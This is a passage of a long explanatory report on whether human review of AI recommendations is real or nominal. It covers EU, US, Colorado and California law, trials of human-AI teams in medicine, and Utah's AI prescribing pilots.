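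One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots lost control while flying by hand. They made mistakes, but automation had left them little practice at flying in those conditions, and they had to take over when their instruments were unreliable. Elish argues that people tend to blame the nearest human for more than that person could control.

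This risk differs from the one in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, where a judge fears blame for rejecting a recommendation. A reviewer who faces both risks may be punished for an override that goes wrong, as the Polish clerks feared, or blamed for approving a mistake that later becomes a scandal. The manager who set her quota might escape blame in both cases, and would then have little reason to change it.

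Reviewers should not be excused altogether either, since a doctor who could have opened a file and chose not to should answer for that. But if she had only 1.2 seconds per claim, whoever decided how many claims she had to process is mostly responsible.

### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions cover contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still ask for human intervention and contest the result.

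The word "solely" creates an obvious loophole, because an organisation can have somebody click "approve". European regulators tried to close it with guidelines under which an organisation can't avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

The SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 dealt with another gap. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay. A woman who had been refused a loan asked the agency how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information, arguing that the lender made the decision. The lender didn't know how the score worked, so it couldn't give her an explanation either.

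The EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused almost every consumer loan application from people with poor scores. Under the ruling, the legal question is what role the score played in the outcome, rather than who formally made the decision.

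The court didn't specify how strong the influence must be. Low scores and refusals would also coincide if loan officers independently reached the same conclusions, although that is implausible when they have little other information. A doctor who has examined the patient does have other information, so courts would need better evidence of the score's influence, such as how she decides similar cases without one.

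Eric Loomis received a six-year prison sentence after the judge had seen a high score from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose formula is secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider such scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison somebody or for how long. The court relied on judges' own explanations, requiring them to state which other factors support the sentence. It also required reports that contain a score to include warnings about its limits.

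Loomis's judge said he had used the score only to corroborate his own conclusions and would have imposed the same sentence without it. He may have been right, but he couldn't have known this by reflecting on it. The estate agents who wrongly denied that a listing price had swayed them were presumably also sincere. Written reasons let an appeal court check whether a sentence is defensible, but they can't show whether the judge would have imposed a shorter one without seeing the score.

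### A law that names automation bias

Unlike these rules, the EU's AI Act covers how companies build systems as well as how people use them. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending, education and public benefits. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, remain alert to automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it.

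These duties were supposed to apply from August 2026. In May 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, so there is no record yet of how well the duties work.

Automation bias is the only psychological bias the EU AI Act names. According to Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the Act appears to be the first EU law to explicitly mention a cognitive bias. They consider singling it out somewhat arbitrary, since overseers also have other biases, including a reluctance to follow good advice.

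They have two more serious objections. The first is that the Act makes the provider, the company that develops the system, responsible for enabling overseers to remain aware of the bias, although the bias occurs at the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The provider can put a warning on the screen but can't reduce a clerk's quota. The second is that awareness may not achieve much, as the results from the trained doctors in Pakistan suggest.

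The other objection is that it is hard to prove automation bias affected a decision. A regulator would need to know what the overseer would have decided without the bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier note that many decisions have no clear right answer to compare with. They propose that the technical standards accompanying the Act should refer to current research on automation bias, and that both providers and deployers should be accountable for it.

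Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't mention time for review, though a regulator could reasonably count that as support.

Lawyers may disagree about whether the Polish system would have met the Act's requirements. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reads Article 14 as requiring that a human be able to override the system, not just be present, and the Polish clerks had a button for overriding it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that rubber-stamping falls short because the Act requires a system to be "effectively" overseen. It adds that a person who monitors a system and steps in when necessary may protect people better than one who perfunctorily approves every decision. The second reading seems closer to the Act's purpose, since clerks who would miss their targets by using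 the button aren't really able to override the system.

The Act also requires systems to keep logs, but *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a record can satisfy this duty and still be useless as evidence of oversight. For example, the entry "approved at 10:42" doesn't show what the overseer had seen by then or whether she could have stopped the decision.

For facial recognition and similar systems, Article 14 requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. The second check helps less if a resemblance that misleads one person is likely to mislead the other. If each would wrongly confirm 20% of false matches and their errors were independent, both would confirm 4%. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, both would confirm 12%, by the formula given earlier for two radiologists.

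### Advice a doctor is able to check

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some clinical software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify, so programs that mark tumours on mammograms are still regulated as devices.

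The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. The 2022 version treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options. Under the new guidance, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the product meets the other conditions.

The exemption gives developers a commercial reason to make advice checkable, which few other laws do. But it concerns whether doctors could check the advice, so a company can qualify even if no doctor ever opens the page that explains the inputs, logic and supporting evidence. The January change may also make checking less likely, because doctors have to choose among three options but can simply accept a single recommendation.

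### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189, passed in May 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers technology that "materially influences" decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. An organisation that uses such a tool must tell people so. If the decision goes against someone, that person gets an explanation of the tool's role and can ask for what the law calls "meaningful human review".

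An employer could avoid all this by saying that the recruiter made up her own mind. The state's attorney general adopted rules in November that put the burden of proof on the employer. As Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, explains, the rules presume that a score or recommendation influenced a decision if somebody reviewed it before or during the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the decision-maker:

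- independently reviewed substantial information other than the output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority and expertise to conduct her own review

Evidence that the employer made a decision inconsistent with the output also helps rebut the presumption. In one example from the rules, a hiring manager looks at work samples, interviews each candidate and sees their AI scores. The presumption applies because she saw the scores, but her employer can probably rebut it by documenting her review. The employer couldn't rebut it if she had simply hired the top-ranked candidate.

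These rules still allow nominal review. An employer whose recruiters copy the ranking can comply by giving notice, explaining rejections within 30 days and, if a candidate requests a human review, completing it without help from AI within 45 days. Employers can therefore either prove that the first review was real or offer a second one. The second review protects only people who ask for it, who may be very few, judging by the insurance figures. According to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the rules also specify when a company may decline a request.

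The rebuttal evidence is sensible, but it doesn't prove independence. An employer could have produced such evidence for the analysts in the Anthropic trial, even though coin flips settled most of their analytical decisions. The override evidence is weaker still, because a company could collect a few token overrides a month, and most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study made worse decisions when they overrode the algorithm.

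The timing condition may be the most promising feature of the rules. As Staney quotes it, the presumption applies to output that somebody reviews "before or during" the decision. An employer could therefore try to avoid the presumption by having recruiters record a decision before they see any score. Deciding first has had mixed results as a way to improve decisions, but a dated first decision is much better evidence of independent judgment than a description of the process. An earlier draft in the Colorado Attorney General's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) had similar criteria, including whether the decision-maker saw the output before deciding and whether she saw the primary evidence or only the output.

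In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected to the presumption on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, asking the state to narrow it to the standard in the statute and complaining that the draft's requirements went beyond the law. The presumption does cover some harmless uses, such as when a recruiter glances at a score and ignores it. But the employer can show what the recruiter looked at much more easily than a rejected candidate can, which is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the employer.

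The law may also miss influential advice that contains no score. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), as the Senate amended it in May, excluded some tools that only summarise or organise information for human review. A summary that leaves out half a candidate's experience could change a decision as much as a low score would.

It is unclear when anyone will test these rules in court. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and must allow 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed. Enforcement is also on hold until two weeks after a judge rules in a case brought by xAI, an AI company.

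California's new rules take effect on the same day, but *A view from DC* explains that they apply only where a business uses a tool without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). A person counts as involved if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. If a recruiter does all this, California's rules don't cover her employer, whereas Colorado presumes that the same employer is covered until it produces the evidence.

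California's legislature also passed a bill in 2026 on discipline and dismissal. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that it would require a human to "corroborate" the output if an employer relies primarily on an automated system. As of mid-September, the governor had not signed or vetoed the bill. "Corroborate" is an unfortunate word, because a manager who sets out to corroborate a dismissal will look for evidence that supports it.

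### Does requiring oversight make things worse?

Ben Green, who ran the experiments on bail and loan decisions with Yiling Chen, argued in 2022 that laws like these can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms and found that people can't do what the policies ask, since experiments show that they are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. He also argued that the policies legitimise flawed tools, because an agency can answer critics of a controversial algorithm by promising that a person will make the final decision. If that person can't catch the errors, the public gets a false sense of security, and the agency can blame front-line staff for failures.

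Green proposed moving the burden from the individual to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and present evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review and reject the agency's proposal.

Poland fits Green's argument well. Clerks officially had the final say, but they could not correct the formula, and institutions eventually did. The strongest evidence on the other side came after Green wrote, from the Colorado child-protection trial. Children did better when staff could see a score, and staff with the score probably did at least as well as the score alone would have. The trial shows that people can add something under good conditions, but it doesn't justify policies that require a human signature without checking for those conditions, which were Green's main target.

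*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines effective oversight by its results, as oversight that reduces how often harm occurs and how severe it is. It also says oversight may need to be spread across several people or organisations. Under this definition, a clerk who approves everything isn't providing effective oversight, so an agency couldn't point to her as a safeguard. But the definition helps only if somebody measures the harm, and most of the laws described here don't require that.

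Abandoning oversight duties could also backfire, because an agency with no duty to involve a person might automate the whole decision instead of dropping the algorithm. Green's proposal avoids this by requiring agencies to justify the algorithm too, but a legislature that accepted his criticism and not his proposal would leave people with less protection than they have now.

### Who has to prove what

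| Law | Developer | Organisation using the system | Reviewer | Evidence that review was real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | A seller of scores may count as the decision-maker | Offer human intervention in some cases | No separate duty | Authority, competence and use of all relevant data, under the guidelines |
| EU AI Act | Make the system possible to understand, override and stop | Assign competent people with authority and support; keep logs | No separate duty | No fixed test |
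| *Loomis* | None | Include warnings with the score | Judge must give other reasons for the sentence | The written reasons |
| FDA guidance | Show the basis for each recommendation to qualify for the exemption | None | None | None |
| Colorado | Supply instructions, including for human review | Give notice and explanations; offer review; keep records | Consider primary evidence and not default to the output, in reviews on request | Other information considered, time, authority and expertise |
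| California | – | Give notice, and usually an opt-out or appeal, if no person is involved | Interpret and analyse the output with other information | Ability to interpret it, analysis and authority |

Most of these duties fall on organisations, which partly answers Elish. However, the reviewer can still face professional discipline or malpractice liability, and the EU withdrew a proposed directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to prove their claims.

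Only Colorado's rules explicitly address review time, which makes them the most useful of these laws against the problem in the Polish job centres, though they are also the least tested.

### Finding out whether a review is real

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends that inspectors look at how often reviewers reject outputs and why, how long they spend, and what training they have. It warns that a high correction rate isn't necessarily good, so inspectors should also read individual cases. Similarly, a low number of complaints may mean that people don't know how to complain or are afraid to.

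An organisation could learn more by hiding the advice in a random sample of cases. Suppose staff disagree with the AI in 20% of cases when they can't see its output and 5% when they can. By the measure described at the beginning, that is an acceptance rate of 0.75. If the cases are independent, detecting a difference this large would take only about 75 cases with the advice hidden and 75 with it shown, which a busy job centre could collect within weeks.

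To find out whether the advice improves decisions, the agency would also need to follow up the cases in which staff with and without advice tend to disagree. If staff who see the advice are approving mistakes they would otherwise have caught, changing their workload may help more than another warning about automation bias. If the clerk in the example had a quota of 45 files a day instead of 60, she could reject up to 13 recommendations instead of eight. That is 29% of her files, enough to act on her view that the system is wrong in a quarter of them.

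## If the AI is more accurate, should the human simply defer?

When an AI is more accurate than the person it advises, that person's independent judgment leads to more mistakes, which usually harm somebody else. A clerk who has time to reject a quarter of a system's recommendations will do harm if most of the rejected ones were right. If a program reads scans more accurately than a hospital's radiologists, a patient might reasonably want the radiologists to follow it every time.

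### Meehl and the formula

The psychologist Paul Meehl made the classic case for deference in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts with simple formulas at predicting outcomes such as whether a student would do well or a parolee would reoffend. The formulas did at least as well in all but one. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Experts were clearly better in at most 16% of the studies. Experts did especially badly relative to the formulas when the evidence included an interview, which experts tend to value highly.

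In a 1989 review, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reported that clinicians who could override a formula generally did worse than if they had always followed it, because they found too many exceptions. Most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study had the same problem. In theory, an expert who sees the formula's answer and rejects it only when she knows better should do better than either the formula or the expert alone.

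Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose a doctor is right on 80% of yes-or-no cases, and her errors are unrelated to the AI's.

| AI's accuracy | Cases on which they disagree | Doctor is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32% | 50% |
| 90% | 26% | 31% |
| 95% | 23% | 17% |
| 99% | 21% | 4% |

The doctor is equally skilled in every row, but as the AI improves, she is less likely to be right when she disagrees with it. To justify overriding an AI that is right 99% of the time, she needs evidence that is about 25 times as likely to appear when the AI is wrong as when it is right. Her feeling of certainty is unlikely to be evidence that strong.

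The argument for deferring applies only where the AI is more accurate, which someone has to establish for each task. In the Wisconsin bail trial, for example, the tool alone did worse than the judge at avoiding mistakes about violent crime.

### Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that each measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. To compare different kinds of scores, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the gain would be about 6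 points and the loss about 2.

The loss depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI did, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). One of the experiments shows both patterns, with the same AI accuracy and the same kind of participants. The last column, calculated for this report, assumes that the person's errors are unrelated to the AI's.

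| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | At least one of them right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

In both tasks, always choosing correctly between the person's answer and the AI's would have added about 15 points to the better of their two scores. People gained 9 of those points with the birds, but with the reviews they fell 4 points below the better score. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are bad at a task are also bad at telling when to trust the AI. That seems plausible for the reviews, because random guessing would get half of them right. Many of the right answers people could have contributed were probably lucky guesses, which they couldn't have told apart from their wrong ones.

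People and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when the task was to choose among fixed options (*g* = −0.27), but not when it was to create something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19, which could be due to chance). In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. Only three experiments divided the work in advance.

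These results mostly concern older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the first analysis. It found the same pattern, with a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a loss of 0.35 against the better of the person or the AI alone. The two analyses' confidence intervals overlap, so this doesn't show that the loss has grown.

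Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the newer analysis included a test of the AI alone, so most research on generative AI can't show whether people would have done better by deferring. The comparison with "the better of the two" also exaggerates the loss somewhat. If a person and an AI are equally good, one of them will score higher by luck, and the combination then has to beat that lucky score. Luck is unlikely to explain a loss as large as 0.54, but it could explain some of the smaller ones.

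### What doctors leave unused

The best-known medical example is the GPT-4 trial mentioned earlier, Goh and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). Physicians with the model scored only 2 points higher than those without it (confidence interval −4 to 8) and 16 points lower than the model alone. Even an 8-point benefit would have been less than half of the 18-point gap between unaided physicians and the model. Every physician whose transcript survived had used the model, so they weren't ignoring it.

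However, the physicians wrote their own questions, while the researchers prepared the prompt used when the model worked alone. Some of the gap may therefore come from the physicians asking worse questions, and deferring more to the answers wouldn't have closed that part of it. GPT-4 is also several generations old.

Later trials have found larger benefits. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports that students with a language model put the right diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% without one. In one case, 85% of the students with the model got the diagnosis and none of those without it did. These results fit the finding that AI helps most when it is much better than the person. They don't show that the students exercised any judgment, because copying the model would have produced the same scores.

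In Cusacovich and colleagues' trial with family doctors, the AI assistant's main suggestion was right in about 64% of the consultations where doctors could see it. The doctors' own first diagnosis was right in 57% of those consultations, compared with 48% of consultations without visible advice, though that difference could be due to chance. By this rough comparison, the doctors gained a little over half of what the AI could have added. But the AI had only the information that the doctors' questions had revealed, so it couldn't have reached 64% by itself.

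*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that used the records of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists assessed each patient, one of them with AMIE, an experimental AI system from Google. Specialists who didn't know which assessment was which preferred the AI-assisted one 47% of the time and the unassisted one 33% of the time. They found clinically significant errors in 13% of the assisted assessments and 24% of the unassisted ones.

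That is a large improvement, though the study used past records and didn't measure patients' health. The trial randomised cardiologists to work with or without AMIE, so it doesn't show whether they improved on AMIE's own assessments. If AMIE alone would have made errors in 8% of cases, the cardiologists made its advice worse, but if it would have made them in 20%, they improved it.

### Dividing the work

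In *AutoAnalysis*, experiments tended to have better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, whether the combination was compared with people alone or with the better of the two working alone. This is a correlation, and the experiments may have differed in other ways. A much larger trial has tested one way of dividing the work.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial whose detection rates and workload appeared earlier. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*). The 44% fall in reading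 work implies that only about 12% of examinations got a second reading.

The trial mainly tested whether more women in the AI group would develop cancer between screening rounds after a clear result. According to epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026), 1.55 women per 1,000 did so in the AI group, compared with 1.76 per 1,000 in the standard double reading group. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI-supported programme met the trial's standard for being no worse, but it may not have been better. Screening found 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group. Sánchez describes an interim analysis in which 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm.

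The extra detections are hard to interpret. Radiologists with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer cancers per 1,000 appeared before the next screening. Most of the extra cancers would presumably have been found later or never caused trouble. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* interprets the extra detections as a real benefit, because most of the cancers were small but invasive and hadn't spread to the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds would provide better evidence.

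In the MASAI trial, a radiologist read every mammogram. The AI's scores determined which women got a second reader, and the AI also gave the radiologists advice. The trial therefore supports moving human effort to the cases that need it most, at least in a programme that can provide one reader for everybody. It is sometimes taken as a case for letting AI decide, but it didn't test what would happen if nobody read the low-scoring examinations.

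### Broken legs

Meehl himself gave the best-known reason to depart from a formula. In his example, a formula predicts with 90% confidence that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. A broken leg is an unusually good reason to override a formula because anyone can verify it, the formula had no information about it, and it almost certainly changes the outcome. None of this is true of a judge's impression that a defendant seems sorry.

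In the cardiology trial, two scans gave different figures for how well a patient's heart was pumping. AMIE, which didn't have the dates of the tests, concluded that one of the figures must be wrong. The cardiologist checked the patient's chart and found that both were right, because the patient had received treatment between the scans.

Better access to records would prevent that mistake, so this reason for human judgment will weaken as AI systems receive more information. A person can also tell a language model about the broken leg, whereas a formula from the 1950s had no input for it. When AMIE invented an abnormality that wasn't in a patient's imaging report, a cardiologist questioned the claim and AMIE withdrew it. That is reassuring only if AMIE would keep a correct claim under the same questioning, and the example doesn't show whether it would.

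Even if the AI is more accurate, there is still some reason for human judgment, because some facts are available only to the person in the room. A nurse may notice, for instance, that a patient is frightened of her husband and answers differently when he leaves. But the nurse has to meet the patient to notice this, and someone who only approves recommendations from a list knows nothing about the patient that the AI doesn't.

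A more sweeping version of the argument is that statistics describe populations and can't settle what is true of one patient. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, say that clinical judgment must bridge this gap. They are right that a pneumonia detector can be 95% sensitive and still leave a doctor unsure about a particular patient. But the doctor's judgment also comes from earlier patients and has its own error rate. If her error rate is higher than the detector's, uncertainty about the individual patient is a reason to rely on her judgment less.

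### When conditions change

An AI's record is evidence of how it will perform on new cases only if those cases resemble past ones. Toma and Yusupov mention fracture classifiers that became much worse at recognising healthy bones when researchers tested them on children's wrists, because growing bones look different. They also cite a review in which most radiology algorithms were less accurate at hospitals that had not supplied their data.

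More capable systems may work well in a wider range of conditions, but someone still has to test whether they do. Meehl's successors could assume that a published formula stayed the same, whereas an update can change a hospital's software overnight.

This is a good reason to hide the AI's advice in a random sample of cases, as described in the previous section, but a poor reason to review every case. Most participants in the heart-sound trial didn't notice that the AI had broken down. Routine approvals can't reveal a failing system, since reviewers who approve everything will agree with it as often as with a good one. Toma and Yusupov also suggest software that warns doctors when a patient is unlike those in the training data.

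### Goals that the prediction leaves out

Even with a perfect risk score, the judges in Virginia would have had to decide how much a defendant's youth should count. This reason not to simply defer would remain however accurate the AI became.

An individual doesn't necessarily have to weigh the goals again in every case. A health service could decide in public how many unnecessary scans it will accept to catch one more cancer, and build the answer into its software. That might be fairer than letting each radiologist decide. A person who merely approves the software's output would then be applying goals that others chose, which is acceptable if they chose them openly and nobody presents the choice as hers.

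Other goals are for the person affected to decide. Two patients with the same throat cancer may have the best chance of survival with an operation that takes away their voice, which one would accept and the other wouldn't. An AI's survival predictions, even if they are better than any surgeon's, don't show which patient would accept the operation. Somebody has to ask, though the AI could do that too. A surgeon who overrides the AI with her own preference protects the patient's judgment no better than one who copies the AI's recommendation.

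When one kind of mistake is much worse than another, it can also be sensible to accept the AI's opinion about the facts and still not do what it recommends. Suppose an AI that is right 95% of the time calls a lump harmless, and a doctor thinks it is cancer. If such disagreements follow the earlier table, there is a 17% chance that she is right. If missing a cancer is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary scan, a scan is worthwhile whenever the chance of cancer is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. She should therefore order the scan, even though she thinks the AI is probably right.

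### Answering to the person affected

Jovchevski and colleagues object to some kinds of deference on moral grounds. In one of their examples, a system labels a patient's lung nodule as benign. The radiologist sees that the nodule has irregular, spiky edges and that the patient has smoked heavily, both well-known warning signs. She still discharges the patient without follow-up because she regards the system as more authoritative than herself.

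If a doctor simply defers to the AI and her patient asks for her reasons, she can say only that the system is usually right. Jovchevski and colleagues call this a second-order reason because it concerns the reliability of the source. They argue that when somebody's basic interests are at stake, the decision-maker also owes first-order reasons, which concern the case itself. A person is kept in the loop so that she will treat the AI's output as something she might reject. She may still follow it, but only after considering whether the action is justified.

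Jovchevski and colleagues draw on the debate about autonomous weapons, where critics argue that a machine can't recognise the worth of the people it kills. A human operator is supposed to supply that recognition. If she defers to the machine despite contrary evidence, she is present but doesn't supply it. Jovchevski and colleagues therefore consider a fatal mistake made this way more troubling than the same mistake by a system openly given the authority to decide.

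They say deference can be rational when a system is reliably and significantly better at a task that people can't check, or can't check in a reasonable amount of time. In such cases, they add, human intervention might even be undesirable.

The case against deferring is weaker in medicine than in war or punishment. A doctor can tell a patient, "The system is right far more often than I am about nodules like yours." That reason concerns the patient's own health, and many patients would accept it. Doctors already rely on blood tests whose chemistry they couldn't explain. A defendant's position is different because the court harms him for the sake of others. He can dispute a claim about what he did, but he has no good answer to the claim that a tool is usually right. The court still owes him reasons, however accurate the tool becomes.

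Jovchevski and colleagues also argue that deference can compromise the reviewer's autonomy, her capacity to act on her own beliefs and values. In the simplest case, she does one thing while believing she should do another. They acknowledge that this doesn't apply if she sincerely thinks the system is the better judge, but reply that someone who keeps deferring after the system makes repeated errors, without trusting it any less, may no longer be revising her beliefs as evidence comes in.

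An experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues suggests that people sometimes defer for poor reasons. Participants in a game had to decide whether to cooperate with a partner. Among those who judged the partner very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did so when given advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice had no significant effect when it was labelled as coming from a human expert, so the participants seem to have responded to the label.

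A person who only approves the AI's recommendation can't satisfy any of these duties. She hasn't considered the case, so she can't give reasons based on its facts. An organisation can say openly that the AI decides, and take responsibility for letting it do so, instead of claiming that she can.

### Delegating some cases or approving all of them

Suppose an AI handles 1,000 cases a week. It makes 9 errors in the 900 routine cases and 20 in the 100 complex ones. A doctor has 1,000 minutes for review. She catches 10% of the errors in the cases she reviews if she spends a minute on each, and 80% if she spends ten.

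| What the doctor reviews | Errors that remain (of 29) |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 cases, for a minute each | 26 |
| The 100 complex cases, for ten minutes each | 13 |
| 100 cases chosen at random, for ten minutes each | 27 |

Delegating the routine cases to the AI halves the remaining errors for the same working time, but only because someone can identify the complex cases in advance. If the sorting is no better than chance, delegating is slightly worse than hurriedly reviewing every case.

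*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* examined cancers that Norwegian radiologists had found at screening mammography. The version of the software used in MASAI gave 87.1% of them the top score of 10, and a newer version gave 93.5% that score. A programme that let the newer version clear every woman with a lower score would have missed about 1 in 15 of these cancers, compared with 1 in 8 for the older version. A more cautious programme could delegate only the lowest scores. Better AI therefore strengthens the case for delegation, but a programme would have to decide how many missed cancers to accept in return for the time saved.

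Toma and Yusupov oppose handing routine cases to AI. They argue that it performs well on common conditions and fails on rare ones, so doctors would be left with only the hardest work and would lose the practice that maintains their skills. The first half of this argument could equally support delegation, since doctors would be most useful on the hardest cases. The greater danger is a rare case that looks routine, because it would never reach a doctor. An organisation can look for such cases only if someone keeps checking a sample of the delegated cases.

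### Prescribing in Utah

Utah is testing an arrangement in which physicians review every case at first and only a sample by the end. Bruce (2026) reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the state had authorised an AI from Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's description of the stages.

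| Stage | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician checks every case afterwards |
| 3 | Later patients | A 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a physician |

To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement between the AI and physicians, no serious harm to any patient, and written approval from the state. The AI can choose only from preapproved topical treatments and doesn't treat severe acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The pilot ends in October 2027.

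These limits give patients much of the protection that an individual reviewer would otherwise have to provide. If the worst likely mistake is a cream that irritates the skin, patients lose little when nobody checks a prescription in advance. The same three stages would be much harder to defend for heart drugs.

The tests for moving on are weaker than they sound. An AI whose prescriptions physicians would disagree with 7% of the time in the long run would still have about a 29% chance of reaching 95% agreement on the first 100. If none of those 100 patients comes to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 3%. After 500 patients with no serious harm, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. Agreement is also better evidence if the physicians choose a treatment before they see the AI's choice.

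In the final stage, physicians no longer check most individual prescriptions, but they could review the ones they do check more thoroughly. A physician with 500 minutes a month could spend half a minute on each of 1,000 prescriptions or five minutes on each of 100. If 1 prescription in 200 is wrong, the sample of 100 has a 39% chance of including at least one mistake in any month, and a 95% chance over six months. This helps detect a fault in the system, though too late for some patients. The rule that a physician must see every side effect helps those patients more, provided they report their side effects.

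Utah's older pilot, which allows an AI from the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, shows how officials can use human review to defend a system. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot's suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. Doctronic's co-founder later told Fierce Healthcare, in *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, that doctors were in the loop but that "the AI is still doing all the work".

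The review seems to have been more than a formality. In the early figures, physicians questioned 9% of the renewals the AI recommended, far more than the Polish clerks did. A second physician then looked at the questioned cases and usually sided with the AI, which raised the share that at least one physician considered appropriate from 91% to 97%. But this second look could only raise the figure, because it left out the renewals the first physician had accepted. Finding any that should have been questioned would require rechecking some of those. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review.

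When people openly delegate a decision to an AI, they still have to use judgment beforehand to choose which drugs to include, how much disagreement to accept and when to stop. Utah's medical board said it learned about the renewal pilot only after it was running. State officials have since set up a joint working group with the board, so its members can now question those choices before the AI applies them to thousands of patients. They may not have the final say on the acne pilot. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and that the AI may count as a medical device.
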